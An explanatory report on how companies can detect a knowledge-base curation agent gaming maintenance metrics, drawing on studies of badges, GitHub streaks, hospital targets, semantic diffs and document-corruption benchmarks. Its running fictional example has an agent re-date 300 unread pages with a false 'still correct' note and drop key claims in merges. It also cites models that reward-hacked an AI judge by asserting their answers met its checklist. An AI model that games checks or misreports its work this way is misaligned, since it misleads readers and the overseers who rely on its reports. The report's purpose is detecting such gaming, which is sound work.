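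About 21% of the users responded strongly, voting much more as they neared the badge and almost stopping once they had it. Another 42% showed no response, and the remaining 37% fell into neither group. The model assumes that everyone who responds follows the same pattern over time, which the researchers admit is too simple. In their separate survey of 70 users, 24% gave badges as a reason for taking part in the site.

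In *One size does not fit all*, Yanovsky, Hoernle and colleagues checked the same badge by pretending its threshold was elsewhere. If the bump were a phantom, it should be about as tall around a user's 610th vote, which earns nothing, as around the 600th. The peak at 610 was much lower, and voting had begun to decline well before that point, so the badge did cause part of the bump. The curve around the 590th vote resembled the one around the 600th, possibly because many people passed both points on the same day.

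They also found that the effect of badges depends on the type of user. They grouped more than 14,000 people who had earned the 80-edit badge by how many days a week they edited and how much they did on those days. The least active group, by far the largest, edited a little more just before the badge and then returned to its old rate. The most active group increased its editing sharply and kept it up for weeks afterwards. The grouping may explain part of this difference. It appears to use each person's whole history, so it would put people who edited heavily after the badge in the most active group.

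Using the method of Hoernle and colleagues, Yanovsky and colleagues estimated that badges steered about 38% of moderately active users but only 12% of highly active ones. Most of the heaviest editors would apparently have worked in much the same way without the badge. A manager who tried to spot gaming by high edit counts alone would therefore tend to suspect the wrong people.

### GitHub removes its streak counter

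Removing a reward can provide a better comparison than a threshold, especially if nobody expected the removal. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, used to show each person's current and longest runs of days with at least one contribution on their profile. It removed both counters without warning on 19 May 2016. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) compared the activity of 433,138 developers before and after the change.

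Long streaks became rarer. Among streaks of at least 14 days, 4.4% of those that began in the first ten weeks of 2016 lasted more than 100 days, compared with 2.0% a year later. Developers who already had streaks of over 200 days did not change their behaviour immediately.

The share of contributions made at weekends also fell, from 21.88% in the year before the removal to 21.79% in the year after, and fell somewhat more among people with long streaks. To check whether the drop was ordinary variation, the researchers repeated their analysis with false removal dates. No earlier date in 2016 showed as large a drop as the real one, but some later dates did, around the US Independence Day holiday and in the autumn. The weekend result is therefore weaker than the result for streaks.

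The evidence closest to metric gaming comes from days with exactly one contribution, the minimum that kept a streak alive. In streaks of at least 60 days, these made up 36% of days before the change and 32% after it. Toward the end of long streaks, when people had the most to lose, the share was over 40% before the change and about 36% after. If the earlier streaks would have looked like the later ones without the counters, the counters account for one in nine single-contribution days (4 of every 36), though the log doesn't show which ones.

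Moldon and colleagues doubt that these contributions were useful or of high quality, but they did not measure quality. A single contribution could be a typo fix or a week's work uploaded at once. The comparison is also imperfect because GitHub kept a coloured calendar of daily activity on each profile, so some incentive to look busy remained. Developers could also give their contributions false dates to create streaks of any length. The researchers excluded accounts with more than 100 impossible dates and assumed that other falsification was rare. A company that studies re-dating can't assume this, because it is looking for false dates.

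### Honest work also comes in bursts

Honest teams also clean up in batches and before audits, which is the main difficulty for all these comparisons. The batch of fixes at the end of Masoero's deployment may have been an example. People also set themselves targets. Moldon and colleagues studied developers who had joined challenges to write code for 100 days in a row, and many stopped almost exactly at 100 days, even after GitHub had removed the counters.

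Following a maintenance metric can be a sensible way to schedule reviews. If a page counts as overdue after 180 days, an honest agent may well review pages from a queue when they are 175 days old. Review dates in the log will then bunch just before the limit, just as they would if the agent re-dated those pages without opening them.

A comparison group helps if it has the same honest reasons for a burst of edits but no reward. Suppose the fictional company audits every page at the end of each quarter, but its metric covers only customer support pages. In the last week of the quarter, weekly edits rise from 100 to 300 on support pages and from 100 to 200 on personnel pages. If the audit affects both kinds of page equally, it explains 100 of the extra support edits and the metric explains the other 100. This estimate could be wrong if, for example, the support team also released a product that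 week. The company could check by moving the scoring date to the middle of the quarter and keeping the audit at the end. Edits made for the score should move with the scoring date.

### The four-hour target in English hospitals

A burst of activity may have done some good even if a reward clearly caused it. From 2004, English emergency departments had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of patients, later 95%, within four hours of arrival. According to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, managers risked being fired if their hospitals did poorly.

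Waits bunched just below four hours. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) used this bunching to estimate how long patients would have waited without the target. It found that the target cut affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes and led doctors to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them. It also found that mortality fell by 14%. Someone who saw only the extra admissions could reasonably suspect that some doctors admitted patients to meet the target, because admission stops the clock.

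The reason fewer patients died is less certain. In a 2019 draft, Gruber and colleagues use data on crowding and the severity of patients' conditions to argue that the shorter waits saved lives, rather than the additional treatment. According to a summary on the economics site VoxEU, the evidence strongly suggests this, but this part of the analysis does not establish cause.

Lean Blog's *NHS 4-Hour ER Targets* (2008) criticizes the target. It says that the share of patients waiting more than four hours fell from about 23% to 5% within two years, but argues that arbitrary targets lead people to hit the number without helping the patient. A management blog that relies on BBC reports is much weaker evidence than a study of mortality. Both could be right, though, because some hospitals may have manipulated their figures or harmed particular patients even as the average patient benefited.

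The hospital result shows that bunching can't establish harm. If the fictional company's agent re-dates 400 more pages than usual before the deadline, the reward may have caused 400 careful reviews, 400 false dates or a mixture. The excess estimates how much editing the reward caused, but it can't identify which edits were worthless. Re-dating isn't harmless, though, because a new date on an unread page helps nobody, whereas a shorter wait can help a patient whatever the doctor's motive.

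### Applying this to AI agents

These studies are all about people, and Moldon and colleagues filtered out bots. Gong and colleagues studied AI agents on a large scale, but they did not follow a reward as it started or stopped. Applying the Stack Overflow percentages to a curation agent would be a mistake, because they come from a mix of people, only some of whom wanted badges, while a company may have one agent editing every page under the same instructions.

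Bursts of edits may also be weaker evidence of gaming when they come from an agent rather than a person, because many programs work in scheduled batches. And an agent that games its metric can easily avoid bursts. The agent in the monthly-deadline example re-dated 1,000 pages, half of them in the last five days. It could have reached the same total without a burst by re-dating 33 or 34 pages every day. The company would then need a different comparison, such as a period in which it switched the metric off.

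## Comparing what a page says before and after

To see what an edit did to a page, a reviewer has to compare the old version with the new one. Most wiki software highlights the words that changed, in a display called a diff, but the amount of highlighting doesn't show how much the meaning changed. If the agent turns "Refunds arrive within 14 days" into "We pay refunds in two weeks or less", the diff marks nearly the whole sentence, although the rule is the same. Changing "Contractors may not use this server" to "Contractors may use this server" reverses the rule, but the diff marks only one word. After a merge or a summary, the diff marks almost everything, so the reviewer has to read both versions in full.

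A semantic diff compares two versions by what they assert. Its unit is the claim, which is one statement that somebody can check separately.

### The steps of a semantic diff

1. Strip the formatting, such as bold type and spacing, but keep the targets of links, because a link to the wrong form is an error.
2. Split both versions into claims. Each claim has to make sense by itself, so "It closes at six" becomes "The London help desk closes at 6 p.m."
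3. Match each old claim with any new claim that asserts the same thing, however the wording differs.
4. Label every claim. A *kept* claim has a match. An *altered* claim has a counterpart on the same point that differs, such as a deadline of 14 days where the old page had 30. A *lost* claim appears only in the old version, and an *added* claim only in the new one.
5. Search the rest of the knowledge base for the lost claims. If another page contains one of them, the knowledge base still has it.

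For a deletion, the new version is empty, so the result depends only on the last step. For the 120 pages that the fictional company's agent deleted in March, that step would skip anything that other pages repeat and list the rest. In the gaming history, the list would include the instructions for restoring the payroll system.

A person can do all this for one page in a few minutes. For hundreds of pages, a company would use a language model to split the text into claims and match them, and the model will make mistakes. The company also has to decide in advance how much counts as one claim. If a program counts every mouse click in a set of instructions as a claim, one missing server address becomes a loss of 1 claim in 60 instead of 1 in 15.

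### Retention and support in the VPN merge

Two fractions summarise the result:

retention = current claims that survive the edit / current claims before the edit

support = claims in the new page that a source backs / all claims in the new page

"Current" means still true, so dropping an obsolete claim doesn't reduce retention. Measuring support requires deciding what counts as a source. If the old pages count, support only measures whether the agent invented anything, so an obsolete claim copied faithfully from them passes. Checking claims against a source outside the knowledge base, such as the product's settings, is a stricter test.

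In the gaming history of the VPN merge, the employees' page contains 14 claims and the contractors' page 11. They share 7, such as how to install the program, so the two pages contain 14 + 11 − 7 = 18 distinct claims. Three of the four claims found only on the contractors' page are obsolete because they describe menus in an old version of the program. That leaves 15 current claims. The agent keeps the employees' text and adds an opening sentence.

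| Label | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 14 | How to install the program |
| Lost, obsolete | 3 | Where the old version kept its settings |
| Lost, current | 1 | The address of the contractors' server |
| Added, no source | 1 | These instructions apply to everyone who works for the company |

Retention is 14 of 15, or 93%. Support is also 14 of 15, but it is measured over the claims on the merged page. Both figures are high, but no contractor can connect by following the page. The added sentence makes this worse, because contractors who read it will think they are in the right place.

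The honest merge could produce the same two figures, 93% and 93%. In that case, two offices had described the same program, and the three obsolete claims concern a server that the company had switched off. The one current claim lost might be that the second office's help desk closes early on Fridays, and the unsupported addition might be that setup usually takes five minutes. A reviewer can tell this merge from the harmful one by reading the lost claim, but not from the figures alone.

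The company could give important claims more weight. If the claim about the contractors' server counts ten times as much as any other, retention falls to 14 of 24, or 58%. Someone would have to set the weights before the edit, because people could dispute weights chosen afterwards. A simpler rule would fail any edit that drops a current address, limit, deadline or exception without a reason. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), which tests how well AI systems edit office files while preserving the rest of their contents, reports a strict pass or fail alongside each score. On the first four of its 50 easy tasks, one of the three systems failed each task despite scoring 90 out of 100.

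### The shortened expense policy

The agent cut the expense policy from 3,400 words to 600, so an ordinary diff marks 82% of the old text as deleted in both histories. Suppose the old policy contained 90 claims: 50 obsolete mileage rates and 40 current claims, made up of 22 entries from a form that has its own page and 18 rules.

In the honest history, the new policy keeps all 18 rules, and the search of the knowledge base finds the other 22 claims on the form's own page, so retention is 40 of 40. A reviewer who skipped the search would count only 18 of 40, or 45%, and might accuse the agent of wrecking the policy.

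In the gaming history, the agent keeps the first 600 words of the old policy, which happen to contain 17 of the 18 rules. The missing rule is that trips costing more than $2,000 need advance approval. Counting the form as well, 39 of 40 current claims (97.5%) survive. Support seems to be 100%, because every sentence in the new policy comes from the old one.

That rule was an exception to one that the agent kept, "Employees may book their own travel". Without the exception, that sentence is false for expensive trips, even though its wording is unchanged. The semantic diff detects this only if the splitting step includes conditions in the claims. The old policy then contains "Employees may book trips costing up to $2,000 without approval", and the new policy has no such limit, so the reviewer labels the claim altered. Retention falls to 38 of 40 and support to 16 of 17. Summaries are especially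 likely to omit exceptions because exceptions are often long, rarely needed and near the bottom of the page.

### How much content models lose without a metric to chase

Before interpreting a lost claim, a manager needs to know how much content a model loses when nothing rewards it for careless edits. The most thorough measurement comes from DELEGATE-52, a test that Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville published in April 2026 in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*.

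Each task in the test is a round trip. In one, the model receives the accounts of the non-profit Hack Club and splits them into a separate file for each category of expense. In a new session, it has to merge those files into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger, so the researchers can measure the damage without writing out a correct answer for every task. They chained ten round trips together, making 20 edits, each starting from the result of the one before.

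The test has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and crystallography. Most documents are a few thousand words long or shorter, and the model also receives related files that it doesn't need. For each field, the researchers wrote a program that splits a document into parts and compares them, which is a semantic diff for documents with a regular structure. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score a lot.

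All 19 models lost content. The table gives the score, out of 100, for six of them.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The first three models lost 25% on average after 20 edits, and the average loss for all 19 was about 50%. The first column is the closer match for a curation agent that merges two pages once, and there the best three lost between 3% and 6%. The later columns matter for pages that an agent revises every month. A short trial may not predict those later losses, since Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5 were level after two edits and 16 points apart after 20.

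Most round trips were close to perfect, and the few that lost at least 10 points accounted for more than 80% of the total loss. By the twentieth edit, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had at least one such failure, as did 50% of Claude 4.6 Opus's and 55% of GPT 5.4's. Spot checks can easily miss these failures. On the first round trip, 6.5% of Gemini's runs had one, so a reviewer who checked ten of those round trips at random would have about an even chance of seeing none.

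Comparing page lengths wouldn't reveal the failures either. Missing content explained 70% to 73% of the loss for the weak models GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude models. The rest of the loss came from content that was still there but wrong.

Laban and colleagues also compared 11 kinds of operation, using 14,973 single round trips by GPT 5.2. Splitting and merging had the strongest link with low scores, but this is weak evidence that merging pages is especially risky for an agent. The correlation was only −0.08, which explains less than 1% of the variation, and it comes from one model. The researchers suggest that such tasks require a view of the whole document, and that the model can drop or misplace information along the way. Their finding about style may matter more to a company, because most company pages are prose, and models did worse on ordinary prose than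 on code and other repetitive, structured text.

Losses were larger on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens but 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Varied tasks lowered scores by about 20 points more than one repeated task. Four models scored about 6 points lower when they could open files and run programs, as a curation agent can, than when they wrote out the new text. The tools were basic, however, and a commercial agent might do better.

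DELEGATE-52's design leaves out two of the four operations on a knowledge base, summarizing and deleting, because nobody can reverse them from the shortened text alone. DELEGATE-52 therefore provides little evidence about the expense policy. It also can't distinguish an error in the split from one in the merge that followed.

After the paper drew discussion, Microsoft Research published a clarification in May, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which describes the work as a controlled test of how well models preserve information. The newest OpenAI model in the test, GPT 5.4, dates from March 2026. Scores rose fast in the 16 months between the GPT 4o version in the table and GPT 5.4, so the 25% loss is best read as a measurement from spring 2026, and later models may well lose less.

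None of these models had a maintenance metric to improve, so a company should expect some lost and altered claims even from an agent trying to do the job properly. They suggest metric gaming only when there are more of them than the same model produces without the metric.

### Why one similarity score is not enough

A single number for how similar two versions are would be more convenient than a claim-by-claim comparison, and Laban and colleagues tested several ways to get one. They compared each measure with the scores from their own programs on 9,851 pairs of documents, each pair made up of an original and a model's reconstruction. They also looked separately at about 4,600 hard cases, in which the two documents were within 20% of each other in length. Outside that group, a measure can do well just by detecting that half the text is missing.

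The results are rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put all the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation on hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 as a judge | The model reads both versions and rates how far they agree in meaning | 0.47 |
| Surface measures | Shared characters or sequences of words | About 0.40 |
| BERTScore | Words, by how a language model represents them in context | 0.28 |

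The judge reached 0.63 across all pairs. On the hard cases, it accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the scores. BERTScore was at a disadvantage because it processes only the first 512 tokens, and most of the documents were longer.

Surface measures gave scores that were too low to documents that a model had reworded or rearranged without changing their meaning. The judges, and measures based on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), gave scores that were too high to documents that resembled the original but contained serious errors. At the fictional company, a surface measure would tend to give the honest summary of the expense policy a low score, and a judge might well approve the VPN merge that lost the contractors' server.

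The researchers treated their own programs as the truth, so errors in those programs could explain some of the disagreement. They had tested each program by removing parts of a document and checking that the score fell at least in proportion. Cost is less of an obstacle for a company than it was for them. At their estimate of about $4 for 1,000 judgments, one comparison for each of the fictional company's 2,000 pages would cost about $8. But ordinary pages have no regular structure for a program to take apart, so a company has to rely on a language model to split them into claims. DELEGATE-52 didn't test how well that works.

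### Whether accepted edits improve Stack Overflow answers

Comparing a page before and after editing can also measure quality directly. In *Does Editing Improve Answer Quality on Stack Overflow?*, Mondal and Roy (2025) ran automatic checks on the first and latest versions of 94,994 answers about Python. Each answer had at least one accepted edit, meaning one that the answer's author or a trusted user made, or that trusted users approved.

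| Check | Better after editing | Worse after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the answer to the question | 53.3% | 38.1% |
| Running time of the code | 51.0% | 45.3% |
| Readability of the code | 30.0% | 49.7% |
| Bugs, in code that already had some | 23.1% | 17.9% |
| Security problems, in code that already had some | 7.5% | 20.5% |

The paper's abstract gives the 20.5% in the last row as a share of edits, but it is a share of the 2,154 pieces of code that had security problems from the start. Among the 27,960 that had none, 1.4% acquired one. Nearly all the overall differences between first and latest versions were negligible by Cliff's delta, the effect size that the study of Stack Overflow's badges used.

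Checking whether the code runs comes closest to testing what a reader needs. The edits helped somewhat on this check, raising the share of code that ran from 17.4% to 20.0%. Editors got 4,437 broken pieces of code to work, but 1,527 of the 10,383 pieces that had worked were no longer valid Python after the edits.

Several of the checks penalise longer code. An editor who adds a missing case to an answer makes the code more complex and gives the security scanner more code to flag, even if the answer is now correct. Mondal and Roy acknowledge that added functions may explain the greater complexity. The fictional company's metric for mean page length makes the opposite error, because it counts the loss of the travel approval rule as progress.

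In the study, thousands of human editors, most presumably well-meaning, made changes that other people let stand, yet scores on the automatic checks hardly changed. This gives a rough baseline for judging a curation agent's edits. Flat scores alone are a poor reason to suspect gaming, and a reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a page got better.

### Labelling the purpose of an edit

Some researchers sort edits by their apparent purpose, such as correcting a fact, fixing spelling or adding an example. An edit-intention classifier is a program that does this from the changed text. The classes usually come from people who read a sample of edits. For example, the study of Stack Overflow's badges sorted rollbacks into 12 reasons. According to Mondal and Roy, a later study added seven more, including edits that insert thanks, while trying to predict automatically which edits the site's users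 would reject.

DELEGATE-52 includes a related tool for checking that models really did the tasks. The check was needed because a model that leaves a document unchanged in both halves of a round trip gets a perfect score. Laban and colleagues gave a GPT 5.4 judge the instruction and the document before and after each of 12,409 edits, and had it choose one of eight labels, including one for attempts that made only cosmetic changes and one for returning the document unchanged. The judge labeled 93.8% of the edits as carrying out the instruction fully or partly. The 16.7% of all edits that carried it out only partly were probably easier to reverse, which would have inflated the score.

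A company could apply the same labels to its curation agent's work. If the agent was told to merge duplicate pages but only reworded one so that the duplicate detector no longer matched the pair, the right label would be "superficial", and the edit would be evidence of gaming by effect.

Despite its name, an "intention" label describes only the visible purpose of an edit, so both histories of the VPN merge would get the label "merges duplicate pages". The test of Wikipedia comments had the same limit.

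Labels are more useful across many edits than for a single one. If cosmetic edits rise from 10% to 40% of an agent's work after a metric is introduced, and nothing else has changed, the manager learns what kind of work the metric is producing as well as how much. An agent that knows the classes can hide this shift by adding one small factual correction to each cosmetic edit.

### Knowledge pull requests

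All these methods examine an edit after the agent has made it. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (Martin and Van Durme, 2026) proposes listing the claims before making the edit. It borrows the idea from programmers' pull requests and applies it to documents that need new information from outside sources.

A language model splits the document and the sources into claims, then labels each source claim *covered* if it is already in the document, *absent* if it is missing, or *conflicting* if it contradicts the document. The program drops the covered claims, assigns each relevant absent claim to a section, and sets the conflicting ones aside for a person to decide. The model rewrites the affected sections only after that. The reviewer receives a list of proposed claims and a separate diff of the text.

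Martin and Van Durme tested this by adding material from other languages' editions of Wikipedia to English articles. They compared their method with two simpler ones, one that rewrites each section from the raw sources and one that rewrites from an unfiltered list of claims. The table's first column measures something close to retention, and its last column measures something close to support.

| Method | Original claims kept | Source claims added | Claims in the rewrite that the sources back |
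|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite from raw text | 94.6% | 71.6% | 83.7% |
| Rewrite from unfiltered claims | 94.3% | 78.6% | 85.3% |
| Knowledge pull request | 95.0% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

The proposal clearly helped with adding claims but did little to preserve existing ones. About one original claim in 20 went missing under every method, even though the task was only to add. Some of these apparent losses may be errors by the model that did the checking. But when seven language models answered questions about the original content, their accuracy also fell, from 92.0% with the original articles to 87.7% with the new ones. The new articles were 2.3 times as long, so the models may have missed some answers that were still there.

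The list of proposed claims would also make some reviews shorter. A reviewer of the text would have had 11 changes to approve per article, compared with 25 for the unfiltered claims and 15 for the raw text. No people took part in the experiments, so nobody knows yet whether reviewers who have the list work faster or catch more errors. Without a reviewer, the program left out every conflicting claim. This is cautious for an encyclopedia, but in housekeeping, a new source that contradicts the page is often the reason the page needs an edit.

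The proposal lists the claims that an edit will add, but the risk in housekeeping comes mostly from the claims it will remove, so for merges and summaries a company would want a list of removals instead. For the VPN merge, that list would have four lines: three instructions for old menus and the address of the contractors' server. A reviewer could see within seconds that the address shouldn't be removed. A separate program should write the list, because an agent trying to raise its score could leave out the address or call it obsolete.

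### How an edit can pass the comparison and still be worthless

Each of the two fractions is easy to satisfy alone. An agent can get perfect support by cutting a page down to one sentence copied from a source, and perfect retention by never removing anything. It can also satisfy both at once by pasting the contractors' VPN page below the employees' page and calling the result a merge. Every current claim survives and the old pages support every sentence, so both fractions are 100%, and the duplicate count falls by one. But readers now have to get through 25 claims instead of 14 or 11, with 7 of them repeated and 3 obsolete. Laban and colleagues warn that models trained on their test could learn the same trick, keeping a copy of the original next to the new text. Counting repeated and obsolete claims on the merged page would expose it.

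An agent can also reword every sentence on a page without changing its claims. The ordinary diff will be large, but the semantic diff will list every claim as kept. The rewording might make the page clearer, which neither fraction measures, or only make the agent look busy.

With no change at all, as on the 300 re-dated pages, the comparison has nothing to work on.

An agent judged by a language model may be able to get a good score by claiming that its work is good. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained small models to answer scientific questions and rewarded them using another language model, which marked each answer against a checklist. Under one training method, the models increasingly wrote that their answers met the checklist instead of meeting it. In an excerpt from one answer, which was supposed to derive a physics formula, the model claimed that the answer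 was at least 7,000 words long, factual and clearly labelled. The judge gave that answer full marks. An answer from a model trained by a different method set out the equations and got 0.648.

By the end of that training, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the answers. The researchers told the same judge to mark the flagged answers again and give no credit for such assertions, and the average score for all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. With the other training method, the search flagged only 1.7% of the answers, and the average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

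On a company page, the equivalent would be a sentence like "This page is complete and reflects current policy". A judge rating the whole page might give credit for it, but in a semantic diff it is one more added claim that needs a source. For their final results, the researchers also made a judge quote the passage that earned each point for content, then checked that the quotation appeared in the answer. The same rule would suit a retention check. The judge would have to quote the line of the new page that carries each old claim, so it couldn't count the contractors' server address as kept when the new page no longer has it.

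A quotation from a page shows what the page says, but not whether it is true. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of agents that damage correct work when a user wrongly tells them it is mistaken, includes a case in which comparing the two versions did not reveal that the edit had made the page wrong. A user pasted in a line claiming that the approved dollar-to-euro exchange rate had moved from 0.92 to 0.88. GPT-5.6 Sol had a second agent change the figure, confirmed from the diff that nothing else had changed, and told the user that the file now matched the live rate. A semantic diff would show one altered claim and no losses, and the pasted line could be mistaken for a source. But GPT-5.6 Sol had delegated the edit without checking the company's records, which gave 0.92 as the approved rate, or the treasury's external feed, which those records named as the only evidence that could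 show a later change.

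## Review dates checked against the facts

The fictional company's agent re-dated 300 pages on 6 March and changed nothing else on them, so comparing versions doesn't help. Readers will take each new date to mean that somebody looked at the page that night and found it correct. To test that, a reviewer has to compare the page with the facts it describes.

### Edited, checked and still correct

A date at the bottom of a page can mean that somebody edited the page that day, that somebody checked it, or that its contents were correct. Suppose an employee fixes a typo on the refund page on 2 February. On 6 March the agent compares the page with the billing settings and finds a deadline of 14 days in both. On 20 March the finance department shortens the deadline to 10 days, which makes the page wrong even though the dates of the last edit and last check are still accurate. A check can also be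 wrong when it is made, for instance if the agent compares the page with an old price list.

Some publishers distinguish these meanings. *Last updated*, from the internet company Cloudflare, says that the "last updated" date reflects any change to a page's content, while a separate "Reviewed" property records when somebody last reviewed the page from beginning to end. *About reviews and updates*, from the website of the British cancer-screening trial NHS-Galleri, says that an update may only be a corrected typo, whereas a review means the team assessed the page for accuracy.

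The strictest rule is in the NHS's *Know that a page is up to date*, part of the British health service's website manual. Editors must not use a review date if they changed a page without reviewing all of it. For health content, a review includes going back to the clinical evidence, and a clinician must sign off any change to clinical content.

An honest new review date can be useful even when the text hasn't changed. Queensland Government's *Module 2*, a standard for that Australian state's websites, explains that without a review date, users may think an old page is no longer correct.

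### Date rules at Google, Microsoft and the British government

Google's rules are mostly about edits. Google (2019) says publishers can give a substantially changed article a fresh date, but tells news sites not to "artificially freshen a story" without significant new information or another compelling reason. A similar rule covers sitemaps, files that list a site's pages for search engines and can give each page's modification date (lastmod). Google's *Sitemaps ping endpoint is going away* (2023) tells site owners to update lastmod if they changed the main text or some links, but not for an insignificant change to a sidebar or footer.

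John Mueller of Google said in 2022 that a new date makes sense only for new or significantly changed content. Search Engine Roundtable (2022), a trade publication, adds that confirming old content doesn't call for one. Under these rules, the 300 pages would keep their old dates even if the agent had checked every one. Google also asks publishers, in a question quoted by Search Engine Journal, whether they are changing dates "to make them seem fresh" when the content has not substantially changed. An outsider can answer the part of that question about content, but not the part about motive.

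Google's documentation, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On lastmod Tag In XML Sitemap*, says that Google uses a sitemap's lastmod value if it is consistently and verifiably accurate, for example when compared with the page's actual last modification. Some publishing systems put the current time on every page, which makes the field useless. Figures in the same article from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, put correct lastmod values at 79% and incorrect ones at 18%. A comparison like Google's can expose a false edit date but not a false review date, because an honest review may leave the page unchanged.

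Microsoft uses one date field for both edits and reviews, so a reader can't tell which of the two happened. According to Microsoft's guide to page settings on Learn, its documentation site, `ms.date` shows when somebody last "substantially edited or guaranteed fresh" the article.

Microsoft's *Documentation Maintenance* describes how one of the company's software projects enforces the `ms.date` field. Every Monday a script reads the date on each page and opens a ticket for any page older than 90 days. The instructions tell contributors to verify a flagged page, correct it if necessary and enter today's date. If the page is still accurate, they change only the date. The script then accepts the page whether or not anyone verified it. It also doesn't count a page as stale if the field is missing, so an agent could lower the stale count by deleting the field, although the project requires it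 on every page.

*metadata-updater*, a set of AI agent instructions listed on skills.sh, takes the opposite approach. It lets agents that maintain documentation for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, change a page's `ms.date` only if the page has other content changes. An agent that follows this rule can't simply re-date 300 unread pages, but it also can't record a careful review that found no errors.

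The British government's template for technical documentation has fields meant only for reviews. A page can include the date of its last review (`last_reviewed_on`) and the time until the next (`review_in`), which is three months in the example in the Ministry of Justice's *Adding new guidance*. Once that time runs out, the page displays a notice that it might be out of date. A copy of the Government Digital Service's *Configure page settings* displays this notice at its foot.

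Government Digital Service's *Keeping tech docs up to date with Daniel the Manual Spaniel* (2020) describes a reminder program that the template's developers also built. Daniel checks review dates on weekdays and alerts the owners of overdue pages. An owner who finds the content still correct changes only the date. Teams generally saw more contributions to their documentation after the reminders began, but the post gives no figures and doesn't report whether the pages became more accurate. According to *Content maintenance*, publishers on GOV.UK, the government's main website, can likewise use a button to set a new review date without creating a new edition of the page.

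The GOV.UK developer manual instead takes each page's "Last updated" date from the last saved change to its file. *Review a page in this manual* tells readers they can have more confidence in a page with a more recent date. Fixing a typo would therefore increase their confidence, but a full check that found nothing wrong would leave the date unchanged, since reviewers can only save an edit or remove the page. The review guidance is itself dated October 2020 and carries a warning that it may be out of date, although its advice may still be good.

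### New dates on old text

On-Page.ai's *Websites Caught Lying About Their Last Updated Date* (2026) tried to measure how often publishers change only the date on a page. It started with 370 first-page Google results for 50 searches. Of these, 89 pages claimed an update within the past year and had a usable earlier copy in the Internet Archive, a public collection of saved web pages. The study compared each page, sentence by sentence, with the latest copy from at least two days before the claimed update. On 41 pages (46%), less than 2% of the sentences had substantively changed. Another 13 pages had changed by 2% to 10%, and 35 by more.

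On-Page.ai sells a service that refreshes pages, so it benefits if publishers worry about this. Its data also don't support the word "lying", because an honest check of a correct page also leaves the text unchanged. Health pages had the highest share of date-only updates, 7 of 9, and On-Page.ai accuses them of faking updates the most. But an editor who followed the NHS rule, found that the evidence had not changed and entered the new review date would produce the same result in this test.

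The method can also miss real corrections. It ignores text shorter than 30 characters, such as a price in a table, and sentences in which only dates or numbers differ. If a publisher corrected a refund deadline from 30 days to 14, the study would count that as no change. On-Page.ai states that leaving out short table entries lowers the date-only share, but leaving them out can only raise that share or leave it unchanged.

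A guide to savings accounts looks more suspicious. It had five different modification dates between May and July 2026, each at exactly 11:00:50 UTC, so a person or program was probably changing the date separately from the text. Between 16 July and the audit later that month, 134 of the guide's 137 sentences stayed the same, and the other three changed only from "as of July 10, 2026" to "as of July 17, 2026". That change was useful to readers if somebody looked up the interest rates on 17 July, and false if nobody did. The study didn't look up what the banks were offering that day, which would be needed to find out.

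### Experts check 50 of the re-dated pages

The fictional company can look up its own facts. It has experts check a sample of the 300 pages in four steps.

1. Draw 50 of the 300 pages at random after the agent has dated them, so that the agent can't prepare the right ones.
2. Choose 50 similar pages that the agent left alone. They should cover the same subjects and have been overdue for about as long.
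3. Mix the two groups and give the experts the text as it stood on 6 March, without the dates. They compare it with the product settings, personnel records and price lists in force that day. The agent is not to blame for a price that changed on 10 March, and gets no credit for errors it fixed once the audit began.
4. Count a page as out of date if it contains at least one wrong claim that a reader could act on.

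| | Pages checked | Out of date | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-dated on 6 March | 50 | 9 | 18% | 10% to 31% |
| Left alone | 50 | 10 | 20% | 11% to 33% |

The agent commented "Reviewed overnight, still correct" on the batch, but this was false for at least nine pages. If the sample is typical, about 54 of the 300 pages were out of date, though the interval runs from roughly 30 to 90.

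Re-dating a page without changing its text can't make it more accurate, but the new date could still help readers find accurate pages, and the comparison group is there to test this. If the agent had checked the overdue pages and re-dated only the ones that passed, the re-dated group would have fewer errors than the other group. The error rates are almost equal, so the new dates don't detectably help readers find accurate pages.

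The samples are too small to rule out a real gain. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 17 points fewer errors among the re-dated pages to 13 points more. If the agent had caught half of the outdated pages and kept them out of the batch, about 11% of the re-dated pages would still be wrong. The company would need to check roughly 250 pages in each group to have an 80% chance of telling 11% from 20%. A review that caught nine in ten outdated pages would have left about 1 error in 50 pages, and the experts would almost never find 9. The result is therefore strong evidence against a thorough review, but the agent may have done a careless one.

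An agent that conscientiously compared all 300 pages with last year's price list might get the same result, so the result doesn't prove that this agent skipped the reading or re-dated the pages for the score. Readers are equally misled either way, so the dates are gaming by effect.

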